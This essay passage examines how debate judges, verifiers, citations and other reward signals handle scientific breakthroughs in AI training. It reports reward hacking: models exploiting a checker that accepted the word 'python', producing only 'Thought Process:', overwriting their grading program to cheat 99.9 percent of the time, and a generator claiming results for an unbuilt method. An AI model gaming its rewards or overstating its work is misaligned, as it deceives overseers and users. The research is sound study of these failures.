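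The missing logical steps that Stent described also cause trouble in any debate. A debater wins by connecting the disputed claim to something the judge already accepts, and a discovery is premature when no such connection exists. Continental drift could be connected to the evidence from rocks and fossils but not to physics. A brilliant advocate could have supplied a connection to physics, as Holmes soon tried to do with his rising currents of hot rock, but the judge would then have had two new ideas to assess. For light quanta in 1913, the missing steps amounted to quantum mechanics, which was a bigger breakthrough than the one in dispute.

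The stability condition also applies only partly. The evidence from rocks, fossils and climate was fairly stable, since drift remained probable without any one piece of it, but the verdict on the missing force was not stable. The judge would also have to know whether the pieces of evidence were independent, and a land bridge would have put their independence in doubt. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges can tell.

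### Proposing a decisive experiment

An advocate does not need a complete argument if an experiment can settle the question. By 1926 physicists knew that lava preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from the time it cooled. An advocate of continental drift could have proposed measuring old lavas on both sides of the Atlantic. If the continents had never moved, lavas of the same age should point to the same magnetic pole. A judge who knew no geology could have followed this and asked the critic to say in advance what a mismatch would mean. Geophysicists made the comparison about 30 years later.

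This is the best reply to the problem of missing steps. The judge only has to decide whether the test would distinguish the two views and is worth running, not whether drift is true. This also worked for light quanta in 1925, when two experiments settled the dispute between Compton and Bohr.

But the judge still has to recognize a good test. Wegener's preferred test was to measure longitude repeatedly, and the program that did so found no movement. A judge who had accepted that test as decisive would have ruled against drift. An able advocate could have prevented that mistake with a short calculation. If the Atlantic is 5,000 kilometers wide and took 100 million years to open, the continents separate by 5 centimeters a year, or 40 centimeters in eight years. The instruments of the time could not detect nearly so small a movement. The magnetic test was not fully decisive either, since many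 scientists still doubted its result in 1957.

Advocates of false claims can also propose experiments, so a judge with a limited budget has to rank the proposals. And if an experiment takes years, its result won't be available when a training process needs a verdict. In 1926, the best available verdict on continental drift was that it deserved a serious test. If a debate's rules reward only the side whose answer the judge accepts, an honest advocate gains nothing by arguing for that verdict.

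## Rewarding discovery in training

A scientist can send a rejected paper to another journal, but a model in training usually gets one verdict on each idea, and that verdict changes what the model proposes next.

### How a judge's errors become habits

In a common training method, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model proposes three ordinary sound ideas and one breakthrough, and the judge accepts only two of the ordinary ideas. If an accepted idea scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, the average is 0.5, so the model becomes less likely to propose anything like the breakthrough. One mistake does little harm, but if the judge nearly always rejects ideas of that kind, the effect builds up over thousands of updates.

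Suppose the judge accepts 50 percent of ordinary sound ideas and 10 percent of true breakthroughs. These figures are invented, but reviewers do tend to mark down highly novel proposals. At these rates, an ordinary idea earns an average reward of 0.5 and a breakthrough earns 0.1, so training makes the model less likely to propose breakthroughs, even though they are all correct.

The trainers could give a larger reward for an accepted breakthrough. If that reward is *R*, a breakthrough earns 0.1*R* on average, which exceeds 0.5 only if *R* exceeds 5. But the trainers would rely on the same judge to decide which accepted ideas are breakthroughs, so a wrong idea that looks like one would earn the larger reward too. The wrong idea can easily have the higher acceptance rate, because it can take whatever form the judge prefers, while a true one also has to fit the facts. In the table, the assumed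 acceptance rate for the wrong idea is 12 percent.

| Idea | Chance of acceptance | Average reward without a bonus | Average reward if an accepted breakthrough earns 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and sound | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True breakthrough | 10% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, but looks like a breakthrough | 12% | 0.12 | 0.72 |

A larger bonus doesn't help, since it multiplies the last two rewards by the same number. Either the judge has to get better at telling bold true ideas from bold false ones, or the bonus has to depend on something other than the judge's opinion.

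Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a general version of this result. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and let *J* be the chance that a right answer passes minus the chance that a wrong one does. In their simplified model of training, *p* changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* measures how much the rewards vary. Everything except *J* is positive, so wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. Among the bold ideas in the example, *J* is 0.10 − 0.12, or −0.02, so the wrong ones slowly win. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

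The same analysis implies two obstacles to breakthroughs even with a perfect judge. Training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never produces. And when several kinds of answer are right, the kind that was most common at the start of training crowds out the others, so a routine solution would displace a rare, brilliant one that earned the same reward.

### Which errors do the most damage

Training can tolerate a judge who is often wrong, as long as the errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code and corrupted the verdicts at chosen rates. With 5 percent of right answers rejected and 5 percent of wrong ones accepted, the best average score during training was 0.892. With false rejections raised to 50 percent, it was 0.896. When both rates were 50 percent, which made the verdict no better than a coin toss, the best score was 0.781. Nearly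 every figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

A judge who rejected half of all correct programs did no measurable harm because the rejections were random. They hit every kind of correct program equally, so correct programs as a group still earned more than wrong ones. A judge who tends to reject breakthroughs has a different effect, because those errors fall on one kind of correct program. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur.

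One cited study suggests that checkers make more errors where breakthroughs would be. Its checker rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68 percent to 17 percent as the model writing them got stronger. If the worst figures applied together, the checker would accept 51 percent of right answers and 83 percent of wrong ones, so training would reward wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. But the study measured the two effects separately, so nobody has shown that they combine this way.

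The most dangerous checker errors are those a model can trigger at will. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted arithmetic answers that contained the word "python". After training with this checker, the model's accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after training with a correct one. In another experiment, a model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning. After training, 94 percent of the model's answers consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

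An average such as the 12 percent in the example can therefore greatly understate the problem. Suppose 12 of every 100 kinds of wrong idea always pass and the other 88 never do. Training will teach the model to produce the 12 kinds that pass, and the acceptance rate for wrong ideas will climb toward 100 percent.

One remedy is to let rejected answers be appealed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a method in which a second model rechecks answers that a simple checker rejected. The method uses the results to estimate how often the checker is wrong and to correct the rewards. Appeals work best for a right answer in an unexpected format, which a second look can confirm, but a second judge may reject a breakthrough for the same reason as the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges made such similar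 errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Developers also use judges to choose among many attempts at the same problem. Suppose one attempt in ten produces a good idea, which the judge scores 9 out of 10, and one in a thousand produces a worthless idea that the judge scores 10 because of a blind spot. Everything else scores below 9.

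| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one good idea | Chance that the top-scoring idea is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

After 100 attempts, the list almost certainly contains a good idea, so further attempts mainly give the judge more chances to make a serious mistake.

Not all errors behave this way. If the quality of ideas and the judge's errors follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of the winner's lead is real, however many attempts there are. A larger search still finds better ideas, but the judge also overrates the winner by more. Searching becomes harmful when errors can be more extreme than real differences in quality. Small trials are a poor guide to whether this will happen. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy of a very large search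 depends on how the judge behaves when it is strict enough to accept almost no wrong answers, and that small-scale measurements cannot predict this. A search by thousands of agents, such as the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, is therefore much safer when Lean checks the results than when it relies on anyone's opinion.

### Citations as a reward

Three recent projects use a paper's later citations as their training signal. This signal still depends on the scientific community's opinion, though not on any individual judge's.

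Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and about the same date, with one paper in each pair clearly more cited than the other. About 83 percent of the pairs were in physics. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts. A model had to be right with the papers shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25 percent. Training raised the best model's score from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6 percent.

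A more informative test used 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training data ended, and the best model scored 83.1 percent. Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, so the test measures popularity within about a year and a half. The model also picked the paper with better review scores in 88.5 percent of pairs from the ICLR conference. Those pairs were easy because they matched papers rated near the top with papers rated near the bottom. Still, a model that agrees with reviewers this often may share their dislikes.

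Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model. The second model wrote several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, but three other models compared them by majority vote and chose the trained model's ideas over those of the untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. When the reward came from a judge without any citation training, the figure was 73.0 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on citations.

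In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a reward model to predict a paper's citation rate from its goal and idea, without its results. They used a model to extract the goals and ideas from about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, and sorted the papers into five categories, from less than one citation every three years to 40 or more a year. On test papers, the reward model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.756 with the actual categories, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5. It predicted the exact category 48.0 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for guessing.

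These figures probably overstate how well the model could judge a new idea. Kale and colleagues divided the papers so that every publication year appeared in both training and testing. The model could therefore learn from other 2023 papers which topics were about to become popular, an advantage no judge in 2023 had. The five categories were also about equal in size, whereas very few papers get 40 citations a year.

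Kale and colleagues also used the reward model to train an idea generator. By majority vote, three GPT models rated 51.7 percent of its ideas impactful, up from 30.7 percent before any training. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8 percent of the ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9 percent, though both preferred the trained generator. In a published example about detecting fake faces, the trained generator wrote that its method achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", though nobody had built it. The untrained model's idea for the same problem included no such claim. One example cannot show how common such claims are, but a reward for sounding like a highly cited paper could easily lead a model to make them.

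### ReviewGuard's bonus for high-impact papers

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, try to find good papers that reviewers rejected. They first trained a model to imitate reviews from a collection of 20,861 machine-learning papers. They then rewarded it for giving a rating *r*, from 1 to 10, that matched the paper's later citations *c*:

*R* = 10 − 1.8 |*r* − *ĉ*| + 4 · [*c* > 150 and *r* ≥ 7], where *ĉ* = min(10, *c*/5)

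The last term adds 4 points if the paper gets more than 150 citations and the model rated it at least 7. For a paper with 200 citations, *ĉ* is 10, and a rating of 7 earns 8.6 points while a rating of 6.9 earns 4.4. Unlike the bonus in the earlier example, this one depends on how often the paper is cited, so fooling the judge isn't enough to earn it.

The bonus is still too small to encourage high ratings for papers that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose the model thinks a paper has a 10 percent chance of getting more than 150 citations and a 90 percent chance of getting 5. Rasool and colleagues keep the reward between 1 and 14, so a rating of 10 earns 14 if the paper succeeds and 1 if it does not, an average of 2.3. A rating of 1 earns an average of 9.1. The high rating earns more on average only if the chance of success is above 41 percent, compared with 50 percent without the bonus. For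 it to earn more at a 10 percent chance, the bonus would have to be more than 72 points instead of 4.

Rasool and colleagues tested the model on the 1,000 most cited papers from a set that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers. The model gave a rating of at least 7 to 10.2 percent of the papers with the highest impact, far more than the 1.8 percent that humans rated that highly, but it still missed almost nine in ten.

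The test also makes the model look more useful than it would be to an editor, who cannot know in advance which rejected papers will be among the most cited. The rescue rate doesn't count weak papers that the model also rated highly, and the model's ratings averaged almost a point higher than the human ones. On a separate validation set, the same design had a correlation of only 0.461.

One of ReviewGuard's successes was MMBench, a test for models that handle both images and text. Reviewers gave the paper an average of 5.25, ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, and it later received 1,618 citations. Researchers cite a popular benchmark whenever they use it, so this success is good evidence that ReviewGuard can spot useful tools but weaker evidence that it can spot new ideas.

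### Papers that science recognizes late

None of the three projects separately tested its judge on work that other researchers recognized only after a long delay. Tong and colleagues name this as a limitation. Rasool and colleagues count citations only from the first two years after publication, so a model trained on their reward would learn to give low ratings to papers that take longer to attract citations.

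Researchers call such papers "sleeping beauties". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among more than 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far below that line the paper stayed. If *ℓₜ* is the height of the line in year *t*, *cₜ* the actual number of citations that year, and *m* the best year, the "beauty coefficient" is

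*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*), summed from *t* = 0 to *m*

*B* is 0 for a paper whose citations rise steadily, and 90 for one with no citations for ten years and then 20 in year 10. Ke and colleagues found no natural dividing line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and many papers became highly influential more than 50 years after publication. The most extreme cases often became important outside the field in which they were published.

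How common delayed recognition is depends on the threshold used to define it. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) describes it as more or less rare, since many well-cited papers get most of their credit within three to five years. This is consistent with Ke's data, in which the vast majority of papers had low coefficients. A reward based on early citations would therefore correctly credit most successful papers but undervalue a small group that may include some of the most original.

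Late citations do not always mean that earlier judges made a mistake. One of Ke's examples is a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on what is now a standard way of summarizing data with many variables. It drew few citations for more than a century, but the method is far more useful now that computers can do the arithmetic. Citations in other papers also miss some kinds of use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) also applied the coefficient to citations in patents. Of the top 1 percent of sleeping beauties by patent citations, only 5 percent were also in the top 1 percent by paper citations.

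Averaging over a longer period helps only a little. Suppose a paper from 2010 gets no citations for 12 years and then 30 a year for four years. Its average is 7.5 a year, which puts it in the middle of Kale's five categories. A paper that got 30 a year throughout would be in the second-highest category.

### What other signals can reward

Trainers could use several other signals instead of a judge's opinion or citations.

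| Signal | What it can reward | What it cannot reward | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A valid proof of a stated theorem | A good question or a useful new definition | Seconds to hours |
| Experimental outcome | A hypothesis that survives a test | An idea that nobody can test yet | Hours to years |
| Scored prediction | Being right when others were wrong | A concept that makes no forecast | Until the outcome is known |
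| Reward revised years later | An idea whose value appeared slowly | An idea still neglected when the trainers look again | Years to decades |
| Test on discoveries after a cutoff date | Recognizing a discovery the model has never read about | A discovery the field still rejects | Very little, once the test exists |

A machine-checked proof is the most reliable of these, but only if someone has stated the right theorem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. A model that chose its own theorems could also earn steady rewards by proving easy ones.

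*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King says science suits AI partly because "nature is honest" and does not try to deceive the experimenter. But a reward based on experiments also depends on instruments and software. Cold fusion cells produced misleading heat measurements even though no one intended to deceive. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model that could overwrite the program grading it ended up cheating 99.9 percent of the time and solving 1.2 percent of its tasks honestly.

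When a judge cannot reliably reward breakthroughs, scored predictions could. For example, a model's reward could be the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the probability that experts gave. Suppose experts give a surprising result a 5 percent chance and the model assigns it 60 percent. If the result occurs, the model's reward is ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. If it does not, the reward is ln(0.40/0.95), or about −0.9. The model gains 1.1 on average when such claims are true 60 percent of the time, and loses 0.5 when they are true only 10 percent of the time. A model that announces breakthroughs at random therefore loses, and nobody has to recognize the true ones in advance. This would have worked well for the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, whose symmetry geologists could check within three years, but not for Wegener's 1912 theory of continental drift, which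 could not be checked so soon.

Other trainers could revise a reward once more evidence arrives. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "teacher" model that is shown how a research direction turned out and a "student" model that is shown only the original proposal. When the student misjudges a proposal, the teacher uses the later evidence to rewrite the student's scoring guidelines. The researchers test the revision on other proposals and discard it if it contains facts that nobody could have known at the time. This improves the student without waiting for new results, but it can only use outcomes that are already known. Fan and colleagues also found that quantum researchers can prefer opposite proposals from the same pair. A reward based on average opinion would remove that variety, even though science benefits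 when some researchers pursue what others dismiss.

Tong's test on papers from 2025 is one example with a cutoff date. Even a test that covered decades would take its questions from discoveries that the field eventually accepted. Trainers also could not reuse it as a reward for long, because the model would learn the answers.

### Did amplification fall short?

AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers using a known solution, software tests or a proof checker. Some people in online discussions of alignment think the companies turned to this method because amplification did not work well enough. In their view, today's models reason too poorly to keep gaining ability indefinitely from longer thinking and more copies. If they are right, this is a problem for weaker overseers, because amplification was supposed to help where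 no such program exists.

Leike's report of little progress on fuzzy tasks fits this view, and so does research from 2025 that Rad and colleagues cite. In that research, training with verifiable rewards made models more likely to be right on the first try but could reduce the range of problems they solved when given many tries. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, repeating it will not produce the steady growth that iterated amplification needs.

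One reply is that training with verifiable rewards already contains a form of amplification. A model works on a problem for a long time, a checker confirms the answer in place of the weaker judge, and the model learns to find such answers faster. Skeptics respond that a model needs a good sense of which paths are worth searching, and that the mathematics and programming problems available for training can improve this sense only to a limited extent. Others suggest that models could write new checkable problems for the next round of training.

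Another reply is that the limits may come from reasoning itself rather than from language models. Reasoning cannot make up for missing evidence, and running an experiment is often easier than working out the result. In that case, companies would have moved toward external checks even if amplification had worked as intended.

The discussions contain no direct evidence of the companies' motives, and the low cost of automatic checking may be enough to explain the change. The proofs of autumn 2026 are also inconclusive. They show that a large search with a reliable checker can solve problems that human experts had failed to solve, but the search might have found rare answers that the model could already produce before such training.
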